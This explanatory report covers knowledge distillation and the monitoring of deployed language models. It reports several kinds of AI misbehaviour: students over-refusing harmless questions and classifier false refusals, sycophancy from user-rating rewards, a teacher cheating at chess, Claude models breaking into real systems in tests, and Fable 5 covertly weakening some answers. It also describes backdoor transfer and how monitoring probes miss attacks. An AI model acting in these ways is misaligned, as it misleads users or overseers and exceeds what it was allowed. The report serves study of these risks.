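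### Probabilities, written answers and the student's own attempts

Training a student on the teacher's probabilities requires access to those probabilities and, normally, a student that divides text into the same tokens. Many developers have neither, so they collect the teacher's written answers and train the student on them as if they were correct. This works with any model that accepts prompts, including a competitor's.

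A written answer carries less information than the teacher's probabilities for all possible answers. In principle the student should learn from every answer the teacher might give, weighted by its probability, but there are far too many to list, so developers usually sample one answer per prompt (Cui and Pei, 2026, *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*). If a teacher would name one drug 70% of the time and another 30%, the student sees only one of the names and can't tell that the teacher was unsure. Cui and Pei found that this made each student's answers less varied than they should be, while students from separate training runs still differed from one another. Averaging k answers from the teacher reduces the noise in proportion to 1/k, but the teacher then has to write k times as much.

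Both methods train the student on text it did not write. In use, the student continues from its own output, so an early mistake can lead to contexts its training never covered. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the training text and the teacher supplies probabilities for each next token, which correct the mistakes the student actually makes. This method takes the most computation because the teacher must score new text throughout training.

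### Equal scores, unequal reliability

Developers usually judge a student model by how much of its teacher's test score it keeps. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, argues that this score cannot show that the student is a good substitute. If a teacher and a student each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, they may miss the same 100 questions, or they may miss a different 100 each, so that on 200 questions one is right and the other is wrong. The score also doesn't measure whether the student is confident when it is wrong, refuses the right requests, or copes with unusual wording.

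Wang describes distillation as a lossy projection, meaning that training matches the student to the teacher only on the inputs and outputs the developer chose. The teacher's other behavior may or may not carry over. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), a study of image classifiers, found that students could become more accurate while their probabilities still differed widely from the teacher's. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) adds that compression can change a model's social biases without affecting the usual scores.

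Wang's most concrete evidence comes from models that analyse computer code. A testing method called MetaCompress changes a program in ways that should not matter, such as renaming a variable, and checks whether student and teacher still behave alike. Wang reports that it found discrepancies of up to 62% that accuracy tests had missed. Under deliberate attack, the students' performance fell by up to 285% more than their teachers'. At that rate, a student would lose 38.5 points where its teacher lost 10. Both figures are worst cases, so they show that large hidden losses can happen, but not how much a typical student loses.

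The logical part of the argument is hard to dispute, since no single score can guarantee everything else. How much it matters depends on how often the losses occur, and Wang gives selected examples rather than a rate. Wang proposes a "Distillation Loss Statement" in which developers would name the model's intended use, the abilities besides the main score that matter for that use, the measured losses, and their reasons for accepting them. For a medical assistant, those abilities would include knowing when to refer a patient elsewhere. The statement would be hard to complete when the teacher is a hosted model that outsiders can only query. Wang also accepts that some of a teacher's habits are better lost.

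### Reasoning students and ordinary chat models

Developers often use distillation to teach a small model to reason step by step. The Chinese company DeepSeek used solutions written by R1, its large reasoning model, to train students based on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compares four of these students, which have 1.5 to 14 billion weights, to the ordinary chat (instruction-tuned) models from the same families.

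| Average result | Chat models | Distilled students |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 80% | 20% |
| Stereotyped answers, ordinary prompts | 4.9% | 10.5% |
| Stereotyped answers, general jailbreak | 1.8% | 8.8% |
| Correct moral judgements | 59.1% | 52.5% |
| Refusals to judge harmless moral questions | 0.5% | 32.0% |
| Questions about later events declined | 24.5% | 8.2% |
| Personal data leaked, after examples of refusing | 22.4% | 5.1% |
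| Personal data leaked, after examples of disclosing | 96.5% | 49.7% |

The students' refusals had shifted to the wrong requests. They declined nearly a third of harmless moral questions, such as whether it was wrong to tell a frightened child that the dentist would hurt, but only a fifth of harmful requests. They also rarely declined questions about events after their training data ended, though they could only guess at the answers. A team that measured only the overall refusal rate could have missed these errors.

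Privacy improved in a test where the prompt contains details such as the email addresses of five people and then asks for one of them. The students disclosed less than the chat models in every version of the test, though they still disclosed details half the time when the prompt included examples of disclosure. Toxic language barely changed, rising from 17.7% to 20.3% with ordinary prompts. Models that other developers had fine-tuned directly on worked solutions did much worse, with 41.9% toxicity, and they refused 82.7% of harmless moral questions. Kini and colleagues treat these models as a separate group, but the difference is small, since worked solutions often come from a larger model too.

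The DeepSeek students may never have learned some of the behaviour they appear to have lost in distillation, because DeepSeek started from versions of Qwen and Llama that had not yet been trained as chat assistants. Someone choosing between the two products faces the same risks either way, but a developer who wants to fix the problem needs to know whether the behaviour was lost or never learned.

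### Two recipes with opposite results

*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026), a larger comparison, ran 46 tests on 121 language models and found a much worse failure. In its tests of adversarial robustness, a model does tasks such as judging whether a review is positive, using texts with small wording changes designed to mislead the model. Another set of tests uses such texts rewritten in unfamiliar styles, such as Shakespearean English. All scores are out of 100.

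| Model | Misleading changes | Unfamiliar styles | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.9 | 79.4 | 96.6 |
| R1 student based on Llama 3.1 8B | 2.6 | 10.0 | 73.4 |
| R1 student based on Qwen, 14B | 7.9 | 30.5 | 83.0 |
| R1 student based on Qwen3 8B | 65.6 | 86.4 | 88.8 |

A second recipe, called IDA, gave very different results on the same starting models. It lowered the robustness of Llama 3.1 8B moderately and raised that of Qwen2.5 14B.

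Deniz and colleagues attribute the difference to on-policy training. By their account, the R1 students learned only from the teacher's text, because teacher and student divided text into different tokens, while IDA also corrected the students on their own attempts. A student that copies exact texts puts nearly all its probability on one continuation, so a small change in the input can flip its answer. As support, they compared each student's activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes text, with those of its starting model on 50 misleading prompts. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the R1 students scored 0.09 and 0.07, and the IDA students scored 0.83 and 0.53.

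This shows that the R1 recipe changed the models more, but it doesn't establish why they failed. The student in the last row of the table also learned from R1 but kept its robustness, which counts against the explanation. Many of the questions have only two or three possible answers, so a model that guessed would get a third to a half of those right. A score as low as 2.6 suggests that the student often gave no usable answer. Deniz and colleagues limited answers to 2,048 tokens, and a reasoning model can use that many before it reaches a conclusion. If that happened, an operator with the same limit would still have a useless product, but could fix it by raising the limit.

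The two comparisons also differ on privacy. The R1 student based on Llama scored 73.5 on Deniz and colleagues' privacy tests, while Llama itself scored 78.6. Those tests partly measure whether a model reproduces personal data from its training, which Kini and colleagues did not measure. A claim that distillation helps or harms privacy therefore needs to specify the kind of leak.

### Training a student to be robust

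A student can inherit robustness when the developer makes it part of the training. De Palma tested this with image classifiers, which are much smaller and simpler than language models. The teachers had trained on adversarial images, which have tiny pixel changes chosen to cause mistakes. The students learned to match the teacher's internal features even when given adversarial images themselves. The students also trained for certified robustness, which means a program can prove that no change up to a given size will alter the answer.

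On a standard set of small photographs, distillation raised average ordinary accuracy over six runs from 79.8% to 81.6%, accuracy under attack from 69.0% to 70.6%, and certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%. These gains were small but consistent. With larger permitted changes to the photographs, only ordinary accuracy clearly improved. A teacher without adversarial training gave worse results, so the gain came from the teacher's robustness rather than distillation itself.

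One student also far surpassed its teacher in robustness, which it had been trained for separately. Its certified accuracy on 500 test images was 64.4%, compared with 1.2% for the teacher. The teacher and student were the same size in these experiments, so the results don't show how much robustness a smaller student would retain.

### A preference for owls

Students can also inherit a teacher's weaknesses. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022) reports that images designed to fool a teacher fooled its students more often than they fooled a model trained independently. Images designed to fool some other network did not have this effect, so the students had inherited weaknesses specific to their teacher.

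*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) showed that a language model can pass on a trait to another model through data unrelated to that trait. The researchers instructed a model from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family to love owls, then had this teacher continue lists of numbers, producing sequences such as "285, 574, 384". They discarded every answer that did not fit a strict format, which removed 23% to 38% of the number data according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026). They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining numbers and asked it about its favourite animal.

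The study appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports the main result, across several animals and trees. Students trained on numbers from a teacher with a favourite named that favourite more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for control students, whose teacher had no favourite. The control was needed because training on any numbers might change a model's answers about animals, and the two groups differed only in the instruction given to the teacher.

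The same thing happened with a misaligned teacher, a model that gives harmful answers to ordinary questions. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the student still began to give harmful answers. In another version, the teacher wrote out its reasoning on mathematics problems. The researchers kept only solutions that were correct and looked harmless, but the student became misaligned anyway.

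The filters do not seem to have missed signs of the traits in the data. Cloud and colleagues read many examples themselves and asked language models to classify the data, and neither method reliably detected the traits. A further test gave stronger evidence, because numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano changed students based on the same model but not students based on Qwen2.5. If the numbers had contained a coded message about owls, any capable model might have picked it up. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did affect each other, probably because OpenAI had developed both from the same earlier model.

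### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains why a common origin helps. A toy model with two parameters, u and v, both starting at 1, illustrates the theorem. The model's output on a number prompt is u + v, and its preference for owls is u.

1. Training on owls raises the teacher's u to 1.2. Its output on number prompts therefore also changes, from 2.0 to 2.2.
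2. A student with the original parameters trains to output 2.2 on number prompts.
3. Both parameters affect that output equally, so training raises each of them to 1.1.

The student's preference for owls has risen halfway to the teacher's, even though the student was trained only on numbers. In a different model, the preference might depend on a third parameter that doesn't affect responses to number prompts, and the same training would leave the preference unchanged.

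The theorem applies to models of any size. If teacher and student start from the same parameters, one sufficiently small training step on any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. The theorem doesn't establish how far the student will move over thousands of steps or whether its behaviour will noticeably change. The researchers also demonstrated the effect in a small network for recognising handwritten digits. The student learned to recognise digits without training on any pictures of digits or on the teacher's scores for them.

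### What carries the trait

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, looked for the trait inside the models. An instruction such as "You love cats" shifts a model's activations in a consistent direction:

v_teacher = (average activations with the instruction) − (average activations with a neutral one)

A steering vector is a shift added to a model's activations that changes its behaviour much as an instruction would. Blank and colleagues found that training a student model on numbers written by its teacher produced a similar shift in the student. When they removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, students trained on those numbers hardly acquired the teacher's trait. Undoing the corresponding change in a trained student removed more than half of the effect.

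This account also predicts which traits will spread. Of the 16 animals tested, four (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs) had steering vectors that did not change the model's stated favourite, and students did not learn those preferences from numbers either. The account also explains why different models rarely affect each other, since a shift that means "cats" in one model changes its numbers in ways specific to that model.

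Other experiments suggest that the steering vector is only part of the explanation. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) attributes the signal to arbitrary features of a model's weights. It reports that adding random noise to the weights of both teacher and student made transfer 2.7 times as strong in Gemma models and 1.8 times as strong in Llama models.

The requirement that teacher and student share a starting point has also proved too strict. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many students on filtered numbers with different settings and counted how many ended up with a stronger preference than every control student.

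| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

When students trained on numbers, a teacher with a different origin from the student usually had a much weaker effect. The largest increases in preference between different Pythia models often came after such long training that the student's general language ability suffered. With on-policy distillation, a shared origin gave no consistent advantage. The preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, even though the students trained on their own text and the researchers had screened out any that mentioned the animal. Much of the preference passed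 through the teacher's probabilities. A teacher that favours bears gives "bear" a slightly higher probability in many contexts, and the student learns this even if the word never appears. Most of these models were small, with 160 million weights, and none had chat training.

### Skills and hidden triggers

Skills can spread this way too, as well as harmless preferences such as a liking for owls. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen teacher to count letters in lists of words, then trained a student on the teacher's answers to 11,000 unrelated requests. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, while a control student scored 26.6%. When the researchers restricted training to one part of the network, accuracy reached 59.8%. The best steering vector they could find reached only 48.8%, which is further evidence that such vectors do not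 fully explain the transfer.

A second experiment used a teacher with a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. The teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student trained only on numbers, yet answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and never on prompts with a man's name. In a third experiment, the teacher played a chess program that was too strong to beat honestly, and it cheated, for example by overwriting the position on the board. Students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

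Unsafe behaviour can spread in the same way. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues steered two teacher models towards answering harmful requests and trained students only on harmless data. The transfer ratio, which measures how much of the teacher's behaviour the student acquires, reached 0.61 in Qwen2.5. In Llama 2 it reached at most about half that, and rose sharply only once the steering was strong enough.

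In all of these experiments, researchers gave the teacher the trait on purpose and often made it strong. The effect also usually takes a lot of data, with most demonstrations using tens of thousands of examples, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026). A developer who uses only a few hundred examples therefore has some protection, but not with on-policy training, where Tang and colleagues got about 90% of the full effect by reusing a few hundred distinct texts. The trait does not seem to build up when each student becomes the teacher of the next. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* followed seven traits over successive generations and found that they faded or held steady, except in rare runs where the model's writing also got worse.

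### Screening the data and choosing a teacher

Developers often generate training data with a large model and delete the bad examples. This filtering is still worth doing, because the student model will learn from any harmful text left in. But a filter that looks for harmful content cannot detect a signal carried by how often the teacher writes each number. In Tang and colleagues' Pythia models, random numbers that matched only those frequencies kept 40% to 92% of the effect on the student. In OLMo models they kept 5% to 36%, and in earlier tests on larger chat models, shuffling the numbers destroyed most of the effect. Developers therefore cannot count on shuffling to clean the data. Developers who train the student on the teacher's probabilities can also leave suspect words out of the loss. When Tang and colleagues left out animal names, the effect shrank greatly, though some of it remained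 when teacher and student were the same model.

A teacher from an unrelated family is safer when the student learns from written answers. It gives little protection in on-policy training, where it is also inconvenient because most methods need both models to use the same tokens. The safest teacher is one without the trait, so the teacher needs testing before it produces any data. However, testing a teacher's behavior can fail to show how strongly it will pass on a trait. When Tang and colleagues placed statements about loving bears at the start of the teacher's training documents instead of the end, the teacher became about as fond of bears but passed on much less of the preference. They conclude that developers should examine what the teacher trained on as well as how it behaves. Developers can rarely examine the training data of a hosted model from another company.

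Some newer methods inspect the student instead. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, train on several datasets from the same teacher and look for a weight change common to all of them. An inherited trait should appear with every dataset, while what the student learns about each task varies. The method found animal preferences without prior knowledge of what to look for and removed them with almost no loss of ability. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) likewise identifies inherited traits from the student's weights, and cites work by Hu and colleagues that recovered a trait from the training data. A student's developer normally has the access that both kinds of method need. Researchers have yet to show that these methods would find something as complicated as a tendency to cheat.

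Developers also need to test the finished student, including with the safety tests that people often skip after quantization. The breadth of those tests matters as much as their number. In the experiment with the French-speaking teacher, a test that used only men's names would have missed the problem, no matter how many prompts it contained.

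## Monitoring language models in service

A developer can test a compressed or distilled model before release, but a company that runs a model on its own computers can also monitor it in use. Still, OpenAI took days and Anthropic took weeks to confirm faults that their users had already noticed. Screening for dangerous requests has blocked many harmless ones.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

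On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic (it tried too hard to please). It flattered users and also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that it praised almost any idea and supported delusions.

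OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's checks before it released a model update. Automated tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and personality generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares the results, users seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. Some experienced staff who talked to the model said it felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. No test before release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI weighed the staff's vague concerns against the favourable test results and released the update.

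The favourable numbers were less independent of the training than they looked. During training, a program scores the model's answers using several reward signals and adjusts the model towards higher-scoring answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

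Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66 if the main signal has 80% of the weight, but the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.65 if the two signals are weighted equally. The A/B test also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well on it even if its answers weren't good for people.

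The release reached all users on Friday 25 April. OpenAI watched feedback and early usage over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. That night the company changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation), which quickly reduced the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even small updates. It also said that experts' concerns about a model's behaviour could now block a release even when the A/B results looked good. This change is more important, because a sycophancy test will catch only a repeat of the same fault. Letting experts block releases will also delay some good updates, but OpenAI did not report how often testers have felt uneasy about updates that turned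 out well, so the number is hard to estimate.

### Three faults in Anthropic's servers

The GPT-4o update changed the model for everyone at once, so users' complaints were largely consistent. A few months later, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a more confusing problem. Its models had not changed, but three overlapping faults in the systems that run them made some answers worse, as *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes.

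| Fault | Start | Effect | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | 5 August | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for very long texts | From 4 September |
| Wrong setting on some servers | 25 August | Stray characters, such as Thai in an English answer, and obvious errors in code | 2 September |
| Error in choosing the next token | 25–26 August | The software sometimes lost the most probable token | 4–12 September |

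The error in choosing tokens came from an approximate method that the software used to find the most probable tokens faster. With some settings, this method gave completely wrong results. A workaround from December 2024 hid the problem until engineers removed it in August, thinking they had fixed the underlying cause. The same prompt could then succeed once and fail the next time. Anthropic has since switched to an exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

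Misrouting initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made misrouting much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users got a run of poor answers while others noticed nothing.

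A fault this rare is hard to find with ordinary quality tests. Suppose Claude normally gets 80% of test questions right, but only 60% when requests are misrouted. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall score falls by only 0.16 percentage points, and engineers would need about 250,000 answers to distinguish that drop from random variation. If 16% were misrouted, the score would fall by 3.2 points, and they would need only about 600 answers.

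A larger test would not have helped if it ran only on servers that were working properly. Anthropic now plans to test quality continuously on the systems that serve its users, partly to catch errors like the misrouting. It also says its earlier tests were noisy and missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell their reports from the usual variation in feedback and did not open an investigation until late August. Its privacy rules then slowed the diagnosis. They limit when engineers can read conversations, especially those users have not submitted as feedback, so engineers could not see many of the bad answers they needed to reproduce the faults. Anthropic kept the rules and promised better tools for investigating the reports that users choose to send.

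### Rare misuse and false alarms

Complaints can expose poor answers but rarely reveal misuse. Kramár, Engels and colleagues argue in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that training a model to refuse dangerous requests is not yet reliable enough on its own. Companies therefore add classifiers, which are separate programs that check requests or answers for signs of dangerous use.

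The main difficulty is that harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 10,000 | 10,095 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,989,900 | 9,989,905 |
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |

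The positive predictive value is 95 / 10,095, or 0.9%, so about one flag in 106 is correct. At Michigan, the first Epic sepsis model raised false alarms in 17% of hospital stays without sepsis, yet 12% of its alerts were correct, because sepsis was much more common there than harmful requests are here.

Better sensitivity would hardly change this result, since catching every harmful request would add only five correct flags. Halving the false alarms would raise the positive predictive value to 1.9%. For half of the flags to be correct, the classifier would have to raise a false alarm on only about one harmless request in 100,000.

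If the service refuses every flagged request, it turns away 10,000 harmless ones to stop 95 harmful ones. If staff first spend two minutes checking each flag, the work takes about 336 hours, and the people who sent the requests have to wait.

### Cascades and probes

A classifier that is itself a large language model can judge difficult cases well, but running it on every request is expensive. In a cascade, a cheap check screens everything and passes only the doubtful cases to a costly one. The average cost per request is:

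cost = c₁ + f × c₂

Here c₁ is the compute used by the first check, c₂ is the larger amount used by the second, and f is the share of requests the first check passes on to the second. Suppose the first check adds 0.2% to the compute needed to answer a request, the second would add 40%, and the first passes on 2% of requests. Together they add an average of 0.2% + 0.02 × 40%, or 1%.

A cascade can also reduce false refusals. If the second, more compute-intensive check wrongly flags 1% of the 10,000 harmless requests in the example and correctly flags 95% of the 95 harmful ones, it produces about 100 false alarms and 90 correct flags, so nearly half of the flags are correct. Real results are likely to be worse, because the harmless requests that the first check passes on are the ones that look most like harmful ones. The second check never receives harmful requests that the first has missed,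 so developers set the first threshold low. A false alarm at that stage uses some computing but does not lead directly to a refusal.

Anthropic used a cascade to search its own records after it found that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. A simple scan of about 481 million transcripts looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%, to Claude for a closer reading. The search found the same four incidents Anthropic already knew about. An earlier search had missed one of the four because it left out a set of transcripts, so a better classifier would not have found it.

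The cheap check can be a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations. The simplest kind works like the first Epic sepsis model, with activations in place of vital signs:

score = b + average over all tokens of (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)

The x values are the activations at each token, and training on labelled examples sets the weights w and the constant b. The model already computes these activations, so a probe adds very little work. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind estimate that their probes need less than a ten-thousandth of the computation that a language-model classifier does.

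Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks and combined them with Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models. Their cascade uses the probe's result when the score is below a low threshold or above a high one, and sends the requests in between to Flash. With about 8% of requests sent to Flash, the cascade made fewer errors than either Flash or the probe alone, though the margins of error were wide. They also report that a cascade with Flash can outperform Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. If Flash cost the same to run on every request, sending it 8% of them would cost at least 8% as much as using Flash alone, not 2%. The requests sent to Flash may have been shorter than average, or the two figures may come from different settings.

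### From short prompts to long ones

Google trained its probes on short prompts, but people also give Gemini whole codebases. Kramár and colleagues tested inputs that combined a harmful request with a codebase and averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table shows the results for several probes and for Flash.

| Detector | Short harmful prompts missed | Long harmful prompts missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
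|---|---|---|---|
| Simple averaging probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| New probe, trained on short prompts | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

In this distribution shift, the harmful request stays the same and only the surrounding text changes. Suppose a request contains 40 tokens that each score 3, and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is 0.6, above a threshold of zero. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is almost exactly −1. An attention probe learns to give important tokens more weight, but hundreds of thousands of other tokens can still outweigh them.

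The new probe calculates a weighted average within every run of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest. In the example, the highest average is 3 in both prompts. But a long text gives the probe many more chances of a high score by accident. One design that used only the highest-scoring tokens missed none of the long harmful prompts but flagged 44% of the long harmless ones.

Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. A better design did nearly as well without that expense. Choosing a good design also reduced error far more than choosing a lucky random seed. Training each design 100 times and keeping the copy with the best validation score typically lowered its weighted error by only 0.3 percentage points. The typical copy of the best design had an error of 2.5%, against 6.4% for the simple averaging probe. The copy with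 the best validation score was often not the best on the test data, a difficulty D'Amour and colleagues also found with image classifiers.

The weighted error reflects a choice about who should bear the mistakes. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack, because such traffic is so common, while a false alarm on a harmless question about computer security counted less than half as much. The new probe flagged 6.7% of short, harmless security questions and 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, so people who work in security would get far more false alarms than other users.

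Google has deployed probes based on this work in Gemini. Kramár and colleagues found that the new probe still missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of a conversation, and that neither probes nor language models were secure against deliberate attempts to evade them. They tested only users' messages to the model and did not look for harmful content in its answers.

### Computing costs and false refusals

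Anthropic's published figures show that the computing needed to run monitoring systems has fallen quickly. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced classifiers trained on examples that a model had written from a list of allowed and forbidden subjects. The prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computing. An improved version increased computing by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), these increases still limited its practical use.

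In the 2026 system, a probe screens all traffic and passes the exchanges it flags to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier. The second stage reads the request and the answer together, because an answer can look harmless without the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that this cascade needs one-fortieth of the computation of a classifier that reads every exchange in full.

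| | 2025 system | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | 23.7% | About 1% |
| False refusals | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| False refusals per 10 million harmless requests | 38,000 | 5,000 |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop in false refusals. The comparison is rough, because the 2025 figure comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations in which the increase in refusals was not statistically significant, and the 2026 figure comes from a month of traffic on a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The reduction in computation is too large for such differences to matter much.

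These low rates apply to classifiers with a narrow target, mainly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. When Anthropic widened the target a few months later, its classifiers flagged harmless requests far more often.

### Claude Fable 5 and the weaker model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It considered the model capable enough to give real help to people planning cyberattacks or biological weapons, so it added classifiers to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. The classifiers also checked for attempts to copy the model by distillation. When a classifier flagged a request in Anthropic's own apps, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic said that these fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions and that it had deliberately made the classifiers cautious.

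Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains this caution as a "safety margin" in which the classifiers also block requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. In effect, the company chose a low threshold because it considered a missed case far worse than a false alarm. A fallback also makes each false alarm less disruptive, since the user still gets an answer. Anthropic argued that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

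The fallbacks mainly affected people with particular interests. Silicon Canals reported that routine questions about mitochondria, mRNA vaccines and cancer went to the weaker model. An average fallback rate of under 5% can hide this. If 4% of sessions were about biology, and all of those and 1% of the rest triggered a fallback, the overall rate would still be just under 5%.

A small unsigned test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, gave Fable 5 120 harmless multiple-choice questions through Claude Code. Its safety classifiers blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology and 11 of 15 on virology, but none on mathematics, philosophy or computer security. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. With only 15 questions per subject, the exact rates are uncertain, but the result is consistent with Anthropic's later statement that it had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries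 blocked.

Fallbacks also made it hard for outsiders to measure the model. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, about 8% of the tasks in one widely used set of tests went to Opus 4.8, and in another set Fable 5 refused about 35%. On a test of graduate-level science, the score was 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions and 56% when each refusal counted as a failure. The higher score describes the combined service, and the lower one describes the service without the fallback, which developers using Anthropic's programming interface had to set up themselves.

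The angriest complaints concerned a restriction that users could not see. In its 319-page *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic disclosed that Fable 5 would weaken its answers to some requests about building advanced AI systems and would not tell the user. The company estimated that this would affect 0.03% of traffic, and said it feared speeding up other developers who might not have comparable safeguards. Critics called the policy secret sabotage, according to Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026). By the day after the release, Anthropic had apologised and decided to make the restriction visible. These requests now also go to an Opus model.

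The hidden restriction would also have made monitoring harder. Users' reports had exposed the problems with GPT-4o and with Anthropic's servers, but users could not have told a deliberately weakened answer from an ordinary poor one, so they could not have reported false alarms. Goldman also quotes a milder criticism from Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had recently joined Anthropic. He praised the model but found its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

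Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 on 12 June because of US export controls and brought it back on 1 July with a stricter cybersecurity classifier. It warned that the new classifier would flag harmless coding and debugging more often, and *Disappointment Follows the Relaunch of Claude Fable 5* reports that users complained it blocked many software development tasks.

In August, Anthropic rewrote its biology rules with advice from experts and retrained the classifier. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), this cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Retraining, unlike raising the threshold, can reduce fallbacks without letting more of the dangerous requests through. Everyday health questions and schoolwork should now rarely cause a fallback, but virology, toxicology and molecular design still do, so Anthropic does not recommend the model for professional biology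 research. Anthropic reported that the next version, Fable 5.1, had fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, but more than its Opus 5 model.

False alarms can still cause problems for users when another model answers. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the classifiers also check files, search results and other material the model reads, so words the user never typed can trigger a fallback. Anthropic charges for requests that its biology classifier blocks before any answer appears, and says this helps to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. A user whose harmless question is blocked this way pays for the blocked request and, if automatic switching is on, for the weaker model's answer.

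### Privacy and stored conversations

A classifier that sees one conversation at a time cannot detect misuse spread over several. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) includes an example from Aleah Houze of OpenAI, in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Either question may be innocent, but together they may point to an attack. The operator has to keep some record of the first conversation to connect it to the second.

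Anthropic had agreed with many business customers to keep none of their data. With Fable 5, it began to require that all traffic on its most capable models be stored for 30 days. Anthropic said it would not train models on the data, would log every time a person looked at them, and would delete them after 30 days in almost all cases. According to Axios, it expected the rule to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, but considered it essential for detecting attacks that span many requests. One immediate effect was that the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests of Fable 5, because it would have had to let Anthropic store its secret questions.

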